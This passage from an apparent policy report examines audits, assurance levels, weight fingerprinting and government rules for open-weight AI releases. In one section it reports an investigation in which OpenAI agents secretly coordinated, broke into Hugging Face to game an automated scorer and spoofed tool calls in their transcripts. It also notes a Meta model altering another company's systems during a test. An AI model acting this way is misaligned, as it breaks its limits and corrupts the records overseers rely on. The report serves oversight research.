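| It does not meaningfully widen access to them | People can already download models of similar or greater strength | Inkling's cost and its image and audio abilities make little difference |
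| Removing its refusals reveals little new danger | The fine-tuning study | Training it for dangerous work would not reveal much more |
| Defenders already face models at this level | The strength of existing models | Defenders are coping with those models |

The weakest step is in the last row. Hospitals and software companies may already be losing to attackers who use capable open-weight models. If so, one more model could make things worse by being cheaper or easier to use, even without any new ability. Thinking Machines would need evidence about how well defences are working, such as how quickly organisations repair serious flaws.

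The Frontier Model Forum lists common mistakes for reviewers to look for. Developers may treat a failure to find danger as proof that none exists, select only favourable data, or assume that attackers will not try simple tricks. A reviewer can catch these mistakes without running the model, and before release if the developer shares a draft. But reviewers may disagree about how convincing an argument is, and a well-written document can describe safeguards that work badly in practice.

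### Looking inside the company

Outsiders can check claims about events inside a company only with its records. OpenAI gave investigators such records after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They studied about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

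The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had given many of the agents hacking exercises that turned out to be impossible, so the agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer instead, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so nobody could have learned this by testing OpenAI's public models.

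METR also checked whether OpenAI had given it enough of the transcripts. The investigators began with about 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, found by searching for use of the message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had written it. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

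An outsider checking a release decision could use the same technique by choosing test runs at random from the developer's computing logs and asking for the result of each. If the developer had left unfavourable runs out of its report, this would probably expose some of them.

OpenAI's terms limited what METR could establish. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account, though METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the account notes it. Payment and control over publication also affect an assessor's independence, which is a central concern in audits.

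Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had made mistakes in the analysis, and some of the attacking agents had run on it. METR could not rule out that the model's account of the transcripts was misleading.

The agents had also tampered with some of the transcripts. At least 96, or about 7%, contained "spoofed" tool calls, in which the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR saw only small, obvious trials of spoofing but said it could have missed subtler ones.

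### Proving which model was tested

Even an honest record of a test is of limited use if nobody can tell which model produced it. Computer scientists solve a similar problem for ordinary files with a cryptographic hash, a standard calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one weight in a model's file changes the string, and with a good hash nobody has a practical way to make a different file that produces the same string.

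A developer could publish a fingerprint, a string calculated from the weights it tested. Anyone who downloaded the model could then repeat the calculation and compare the two strings. If Z.ai had done this when it announced GLM-5.3's scores, users could have checked two weeks later whether they were getting the model behind those scores.

In August 2026 Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposed a fuller system. Operating-system makers can publish a fingerprint for each component, so that users can confirm that two copies have the same contents. AI developers usually provide nothing similar, and the model behind a familiar name may change from one day to the next. Tang's proposal has three steps:

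1. The developer includes a fingerprint in the identifier of every version it deploys. It also makes the model run deterministically, so that the same input always gives the same output and a checker can replay a test.
2. The developer runs the tests for its model card in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that shields the work from interference by the machine's owner. The hardware vouches for a permanent record that includes complete transcripts and fingerprints of the inputs.
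3. The developer places an identical copy of the model in escrow and commits in advance to a schedule for revealing it, for example once public models surpass it on every tracked risk. Outsiders can then check the old records against the real model.

Until that copy becomes public, Tang suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove mathematically, without showing anyone the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. Researchers are still developing these methods. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from FAR.AI, describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed ways to get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

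Open-weight developers could adopt part of this system easily. Publishing a fingerprint takes almost no effort, and they need no escrow for weights that anyone can download. The protected test record would help more, because it would cover work done before release. Developers could also put their fine-tuned attack versions in escrow, so that outsiders could check them later without criminals getting a ready-made copy.

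A fingerprint identifies one exact file. Inkling-Small has a compressed version for cheaper hardware, and compression changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost identically. The developer would need to publish a separate fingerprint for each version and say which versions it had tested.

A protected record can also be selective. Suppose a model is so close to a threshold that random variation gives it a 50% chance of passing on any run. A developer that runs the test privately five times has a 97% chance of seeing at least one pass. If it can replay that run in the protected environment, the record will be genuine but misleading. To prevent this, the developer would have to register each test before running it and report every result.

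The spoofed OpenAI transcripts show another weakness in checking a transcript by replaying it. The checker gives the model the same inputs and sees whether it writes the same words, but those inputs include whatever the model's software tools reported during the test. If an agent had faked one of those reports, the replay would reproduce the model's response to the fake and appear to confirm the record. The checker would have to rerun the tools as well, or the developer would have to keep them where the agent could not interfere.

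Even a complete and accurate record of a safety test can't show that the test was any good. Thinking Machines could prove exactly which version of Inkling it had tested and what the model had written, but an outsider would still have to judge whether a determined attacker could get more from the model than the test did.

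## Independent audits of developers

An outside test of gpt-oss or Inkling tells the public how one version of a model performed on one occasion. An audit also covers the developer's claims and practices, and it needs four things that a one-off test can do without:

- a stated standard to compare the developer with
- access to non-public information
- an auditor who is both qualified and independent of the developer
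- a published opinion that gives the auditor's conclusion and the confidence it deserves.

OpenAI asked METR to review its attack on gpt-oss without giving it a standard for judging the results. METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High, and OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it shared neither the thresholds nor the reasons for them. Without them, METR could advise on the experiments but could not have told the public whether gpt-oss had passed.

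### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models. Several of its authors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they could gain from more auditing.

They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. For each, auditors would check the company's claims and compare what it does with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice.

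The auditor should also examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. A company might submit its safest model for audit while a riskier one is in use elsewhere. An audit of GLM-5.3 alone, for example, would have missed GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai released without a comparable delay. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine models, computing hardware and governance together. Records of hardware use can reveal training runs that the company did not mention.

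An assurance level is a grade for how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. It does not grade the company's safety, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees and does | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests several versions through an API, with filters on and off; reads selected documents; interviews key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any concealment |
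| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gets partial access to models' internals; repeats a sample of the company's tests; reads decision records; interviews staff in several departments | Carelessness and cherry-picked results in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Gets full access to models; may examine any decision; follows major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
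| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Sends several independent teams; inspects sites without warning; checks hardware and tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate one $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

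They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, perhaps those that have produced a system within three months of the best during the past year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They imagine AAL-4 eventually being used, for example, to check an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

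Brundage and colleagues focus on closed models and say that only part of their proposal applies to open weights. The best open-weight models would still count as frontier AI on most estimates of how far they lag behind closed ones. The proposal calls for an audit's conclusions to lapse when a system changes and relies on continuous monitoring to detect the change, but neither safeguard helps much once the weights are public. Most of the auditing of an open-weight model therefore has to happen before release.

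### Checking a company against its own rules

A compliance review is an outside check of whether a developer followed its own safety framework. It does not ask whether the framework is any good, which would take a separate adequacy review. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, explain how a company could commission one voluntarily, and suggest three packages:

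| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | The accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | The accounting firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | Turn the main commitments into a few specific checks | Use a detailed set of checks |
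| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company broke its rules | No delay to anything | Delay certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until it complies in more areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Reviewers need specific checks because many commitments are too vague to grade. In its framework, OpenAI tells testers to try fine-tuning a model before an open release. A reviewer could turn that into yes-or-no questions: did staff fine-tune the exact weights they planned to publish, did they record the warning scores before testing, and did the Safety Advisory Group receive every result?

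The public would learn almost nothing from the minimalist package. A company could choose when to be reviewed, show an accounting firm its organisation chart, and announce that a review had happened without disclosing the result. Homewood and colleagues suggest this package mainly as a cheap first step.

Even the comprehensive package is a poor fit for open weights, because a developer could publish several models between annual reviews. Homewood and colleagues list the public release of weights among the actions a company could delay, and they discuss reviews that a planned release would trigger. They expect companies to resist such reviews because a bad finding could delay a launch, but that possibility is the main reason to want a review before a release that nobody can reverse.

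### Auditing the gpt-oss decision

Suppose OpenAI had commissioned outside examinations before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The table compares a fairly thorough compliance review with audits at AAL-1 and AAL-3.

| | Compliance review | AAL-1 | AAL-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | The Preparedness Framework, the Capabilities Report and the advisory group's records | Drafts of the model card and fine-tuning paper; signed statements from OpenAI; a few papers about the decision | Logs of every fine-tuning run, computing records, training data and internal messages about the release |
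| Runs | Perhaps one of OpenAI's tests, to confirm that it took place | Private biology and hacking tests on the ordinary and fine-tuned versions | Its own attack with OpenAI's training software; a check that the published weights match the tested ones |
| Asks | When did staff fix the warning scores? | Who makes the decision, and who can object? | Anything, of anyone, including staff who opposed the release |
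| Could honestly state | OpenAI followed its written procedure in the areas examined | A few weeks of testing produced no evidence that the fine-tuned model was High | OpenAI disclosed all its major fine-tuning runs, and the advisory group saw the results before deciding |
| Could not state | That High is a sensible threshold | That OpenAI's own attack was strong enough, or that it reported every run | That no future attacker will do better |

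The AAL-1 auditor would rely heavily on what OpenAI told it. If a researcher had obtained an alarming score and left it out of the paper, the auditor would probably never learn of it. At AAL-3, the auditor could find the run that produced the score in the computing records and ask the researcher about it.

A developer of open weights could make a low-level audit much stronger with little downside. Companies limit auditors to an API partly because somebody might steal the weights, but OpenAI planned to publish these weights within weeks. It could have let an auditor fine-tune them on a secure machine. The weights would still have needed protection until OpenAI decided whether to release them, since the audit might have shown that it should keep them private.

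An audit of how OpenAI reached its decision would still be useful long after the release, because it would show whether to trust the company's next decision.

Timing is a harder problem. OpenAI asked its reviewers for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it published the weights 25 days after announcing a delay for more tests. A limited audit might just have fitted into that time, but a moderate audit takes months, so the auditor would have had to start while OpenAI was still training the model.

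### Who chooses, pays and edits

Most outside assessors work under private contracts that they negotiate with the developer, and the developer can influence the scope and timing of the assessment and what the assessors publish. This gives assessors reasons to be lenient even if nobody asks them to be.

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay must not depend on the audit's result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. They cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Accounting rules often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. An audit firm that specializes in frontier AI would find it hard to stay below that limit because it has few possible clients.

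Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the companies they audit, and imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and those companies. They also want auditors to be paid in ways that don't make them directly dependent on the client, with progress on this by the end of 2026. Developers could, for example, pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign the auditors.

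Control over publication can matter as much as money. METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its gpt-oss review. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the published fine-tuning paper and an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions, but readers lost information about how OpenAI had revised the paper. OpenAI required the same approval in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol.

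The Future of Life Institute recorded what access developers gave outside testers in 2025, relying partly on the companies' own answers to a survey:

| Developer and model | Longest access before release | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2 to 3 weeks | OpenAI had to approve findings from before the release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 to 5 weeks | Google staff wrote the reports and did not name the testers |
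| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Testers could publish after company review |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | Testers could publish after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not given | Testers could publish without approval after release |
| Meta, Llama 4; DeepSeek, R1; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | No outside testing mentioned | – |

The periods were long enough for a limited audit but too short for a moderate one. Z.ai's terms were unusually generous, but its only partner on record is an academy under a Chinese government ministry, which raises a different question about independence. There is no record for Llama 4 or R1, both open-weight models whose release could not be undone.

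#### OpenAI's terms for assessors

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes an OpenAI document from 22 September that lists four areas for outside review and seven principles. OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases, including whether staff followed the conditions in them, and to test whether its safeguards withstand attacks. It says assessors should be able to challenge the company's assumptions and reach their own conclusions. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

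When an auditor finds a weakness in a hosted model, it makes sense to give the developer time to fix it before the auditor publishes it, because criminals could use a working attack that hasn't been blocked. A developer that plans to release the model's weights should also have to wait until it has fixed the weakness and the auditor has tested the new version. Otherwise, if an auditor found a serious weakness on 1 July and the developer had 60 days to fix it, the developer could publish the weights on 5 August, before the public had been warned, and a later repair wouldn't reach every copy.

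OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

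Those terms are better than a simple right of approval, because readers will at least learn where information is missing. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The first assessments cover models during training and internal use, so they would not on their own be an audit of a decision to publish weights.

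### Cost and proportion

Cost is the most practical objection to auditing. At $2 per processor-hour, training gpt-oss-120b would have cost about $4.2 million, and a limited audit would have added 7% to 14%. OpenAI could easily afford that. For a start-up that spent $100,000 adapting another company's model, the same audit would cost three to six times as much as the training. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that some costs are the same even for a small review, which puts small companies at a disadvantage.

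Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, offer a way to decide how much testing a regulator may reasonably demand. They start from a principle of European Union law, under which a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Applied to an evaluation, the three conditions are roughly these:

1. It gives meaningful information about the risk.
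2. No less burdensome evaluation would work equally well.
3. The information is worth the burden.

Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* lists computing, development work and disruption to a release as burdens. Irregular is a security company, and this is its summary of a paper its chief executive co-wrote.

For example, suppose a regulator wants to know whether a small open-weight model can find software flaws. The regulator could require a $20,000 benchmark or a $300,000 study with human experts. If both would answer the question equally well, requiring the study fails the second condition. If only the study would answer it, the requirement could still fail the third condition, because the model may be so far behind existing ones that the answer hardly matters.

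This reasoning supports cheap screening for most open-weight models and full audits for the few near the frontier. It also supports more testing before an open release than before a hosted one, because information is worth more when the developer can't correct a mistake later. Applying the principle requires estimating how much an evaluation would reveal and what that is worth, and Mougán and colleagues say that regulators have little guidance on this.

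### Secrets and the supply of auditors

Auditors could leak what they learn. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, a person who had noticed a flaw during a security review later used it to access data stored by the bank Capital One.

Companies in other industries already manage this risk by making auditors read documents on site, recording which files they open and dividing the work so that no one person sees everything. Brundage and colleagues also want secure test environments that hide the auditor's questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its model to pass. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Open-weight developers have less to keep secret because they are about to release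 their most valuable file, the model weights, but they may still want to protect their training data and methods.

A shortage of auditors would be harder to fix quickly. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms high on experience with compliance reviews but low on knowledge of AI, and rate specialists such as METR and Apollo the reverse. A joint team could provide both, though it would cost more and could make it less clear who is responsible for a mistake. The specialists may also have a conflict of interest if the developer they audit also pays them to test its models.

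Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six large companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, so demand for auditors is about to rise. If every developer needs an auditor at once, some will hire whoever is available. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

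Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and training academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills. They also want an official body to inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work, much as the United States has done for the auditors of public companies since the Enron scandal. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would probably benefit from such a system.

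### False reassurance and weak rules

A bad audit could do more harm than no audit if it persuaded people to trust a dangerous model. Financial auditors have long had to deal with the public's mistaken belief that a clean audit rules out fraud. Assurance levels are meant to prevent such misunderstandings, and Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its level, scope and exclusions. But a developer could easily describe a three-week AAL-1 examination as "independently audited" in a press release. Brundage and colleagues concede that some standards in other fields would not count such work as an audit, so it would be safer to call it a limited review.

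Outside scrutiny can still help. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields showing that employees performed better when they expected an audit. Neither finding shows how well a full audit of an AI company would work. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, they found only a few early assessments that reached even AAL-1.

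An audit can also reveal little if the rule it checks is weak, even when the auditor is honest and skilled. For example, a company could comply with OpenAI's conditional promise of independent evaluation without ever hiring an evaluator. Z.ai published no pass criteria for GLM-5.3's two-week evaluation, so a compliance reviewer could have checked little more than whether two weeks had passed.

Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional wording with commitments of the form "if this happens, we will do that", and asking reviewers to point out commitments too vague to check. This would make a review more informative, but a developer could still write a precise rule that permits a dangerous release. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, auditors would also compare the company with the law and with good practice elsewhere, so it would be harder to pass an audit by setting weak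 rules. Yet Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has written detailed criteria that the whole field accepts, and that existing regulations contain few substantive standards. For now, an auditor who thinks a developer's threshold is too high can say so, but has no agreed figure to propose instead.

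## What governments require of open-weight developers

Auditors have no agreed numerical limit, but a government could set one in law and check developers against it. None of the main rules in Europe, the United States or China does this for open weights. The table shows whether each one covers open-weight developers, whether it sets a criterion for release, and whether anyone outside the company checks.

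| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Reaches open weights? | Release criterion? | Outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force; Code voluntary | Yes, but the main safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk" | Under the Code, developers set their own | EU officials can test models; the Code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force; companies take part voluntarily | Reportedly not | None published | Government review before release |
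| White House Accord | Voluntary | Only the six companies that signed | No | An auditor hired by each company |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Yes, above a computing threshold | No | Not required, but developers must disclose any |
| New York, RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes, above a computing threshold | No | A state office receives reports |
| China, Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Yes | Matches precautions to grades of risk | Officials describe third-party and government checks |
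| United Kingdom | No statute | – | – | Government testing by agreement |

### The European exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, developers have had to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 53 exempts developers from the first two duties if they publish their weights under a free and open-source licence.

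The exemption doesn't apply to a model with systemic risk, roughly one that is among the most capable and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate others. Even if the developer publishes the weights, it must test the model, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

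By a rough count, gpt-oss-120b fell below that line. Its training took 2.1 million processor-hours, and a processor of that kind can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training:

2.1 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

This leaves out any computing that OpenAI used to generate training data with other models, which might also count. Still, the EU may not have required a risk assessment for the open-weight model with the best-documented worst-case test.

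De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that regulators like such thresholds because developers know in advance roughly how much computing they will use, and officials can measure it. De Mooy adds that they fail because more efficient methods produce the same ability with less computing, and further training can change what a model can do without taking it over the threshold. For example, all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from further training.

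#### When the Code requires outside evaluators

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter set their own limit on acceptable risk, release a model only if it stays within that limit, and send the Commission's AI Office a report that includes the limit. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show that it complies in other ways.

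Signatories to the Code must also bring in qualified independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless they search early and find nobody suitable or the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged safe. METR (2025) included a section on "similarly safe or safer" models in a sample safety framework based mainly on the Code.

To use the second exception, a developer must know enough about the earlier model to compare the new one with it. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant quick tests, and the developer must not know of any difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. This spares companies from paying for a full outside evaluation of every minor update.

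The exception should be read strictly for open weights. Suppose a company has fully assessed a hosted model and wants to publish the weights of a slightly weaker one. The weaker model's scores would qualify it, but anyone can remove its refusals and nobody can monitor its use. Those differences should rule out the comparison with the hosted model. An earlier open-weight model would be a fairer reference, though the developer would then be making a marginal-risk argument and choosing its own baseline.

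The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but if the weights have been published, withdrawal would remove only the official copy.

### The secret American review

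In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a review framework for advanced models. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy reports that the White House decided to keep the framework secret. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore can't tell which abilities trigger a review or what result would count as passing.

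Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out a licensing requirement, but the government can still apply pressure. That summer it used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies have separately agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate early versions of their models.

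De Mooy wants the government to publish the review criteria, give written reasons for its decisions and let developers appeal. She also proposes letting a developer release its model if the review period expires without a decision. That default makes sense for a hosted model, which the developer can still restrict later, but if officials missed the deadline for an open-weight model, the developer could release weights that can't be recalled.

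#### Leaving out open weights

The framework apparently excludes all open-weight models, both American and Chinese. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against proposed restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees with them that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but he objects to exempting open models from safety reviews.

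His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, the closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a mistake by the testing company, and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported exemption, Meta could avoid a review of that model by publishing its weights, which would make it impossible to recall. If the government is going to review only some models, it should start with the ones that can't be recalled.

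Opponents reply that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that users can also defeat the safeguards on closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them. A better answer than MacCarthy's is that reviewers can measure worst-case capability, which doesn't depend on the safeguards. His is only partly convincing because a hosting company can monitor its fine-tuning service and ban customers.

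### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Under the Accord, each company should have controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

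The companies later agreed to these dates, according to Stan:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The auditors have no deadline, so Meta could hire one in December and publish new weights in January, before the auditor had reported anything.

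The auditor's task is also narrow. Under the Accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor checks whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". That is closer to a compliance review than to a judgment on whether the controls are good enough, and the companies could choose any assurance level. An auditor might confirm that a company's monitoring works as intended even if the company is about to publish model weights, which nobody can monitor after release.

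Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all publish open-weight models, so the Accord covers some important releases, but not those from Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek or the smaller American developers.

### State laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law's definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, so it covers the release of open weights.

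Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a developer makes a false safety claim. The law doesn't require developers to pass any test or hire any evaluator, but an outside check that exposes a false claim could lead to a penalty.

The revenue threshold leaves a large gap. Z.ai makes some of the most capable open-weight models, but CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the amount that triggers the heavier duties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will matter well beyond the state.

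New York's RAISE Act is similar, but developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. As first passed, the act would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that ban, which would have been the closest thing to a release criterion in these American rules.

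The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal bill, would go further than either state by requiring independent audits and security testing. De Mooy notes that it also uses the 10²⁶ threshold, so it could fail to cover smaller models with dangerous capabilities.

### China's framework and the rules behind it

China published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. TC260, a national standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Like the two earlier versions, it is guidance. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the second version as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, and noted that this version responded to the worldwide spread of open models.

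TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) recognises that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that a developer can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because their safety rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. The committee grades risks by a system's use, intelligence and scale of deployment, and matches precautions to the grade.

That grading suits a hosted service better than published weights. Before releasing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai could measure the model's abilities but could only guess who would use it and for what. According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), officials also expect companies to build safety into a product's design, development, launch, operation and retirement, but an open-weight developer has no control over the last two.

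A researcher at a state institute told CNR that the framework combines companies' self-assessment with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. If officials applied it before weights were released, China would have an outside check that the United States apparently lacks. But an official from the internet regulator's technical centre said in the same article that testing remained incomplete, including routine professional tests of models' safeguards and for hidden backdoors in open-source components.

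China's binding rules mainly cover services offered to the public, such as chatbots. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets basic safety requirements for these services and took effect in November 2025. A company that hosts a model for the Chinese public has to consider these rules, but uploading weights for foreigners to download is not the kind of activity they mainly cover.

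#### Proposals for tighter control

Some Chinese experts want explicit limits on publishing weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a proposal that the law scholar Chen Bing made at a roundtable held by a court in May:

- Developers of basic open models would register them with regulators.
- Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls.
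- Developers would generally have to keep the weights of the most sensitive models private.

Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological weapon. Neither proposal had become law by August. But the commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on their most advanced models.

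China also has reasons to keep weights open. Cheung and Wang argue that open models help domestic chipmakers, win users abroad and let Chinese government bodies run AI without depending on a foreign supplier. An engineer at Z.ai told them that publishing weights adds little risk because few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a dangerous scale. That argument is weaker for small models, and the engineer's company benefits from publishing.

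Beijing allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from this that officials didn't consider the risk unacceptable. New export controls on AI followed in October, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described them as "not the end of open weight".

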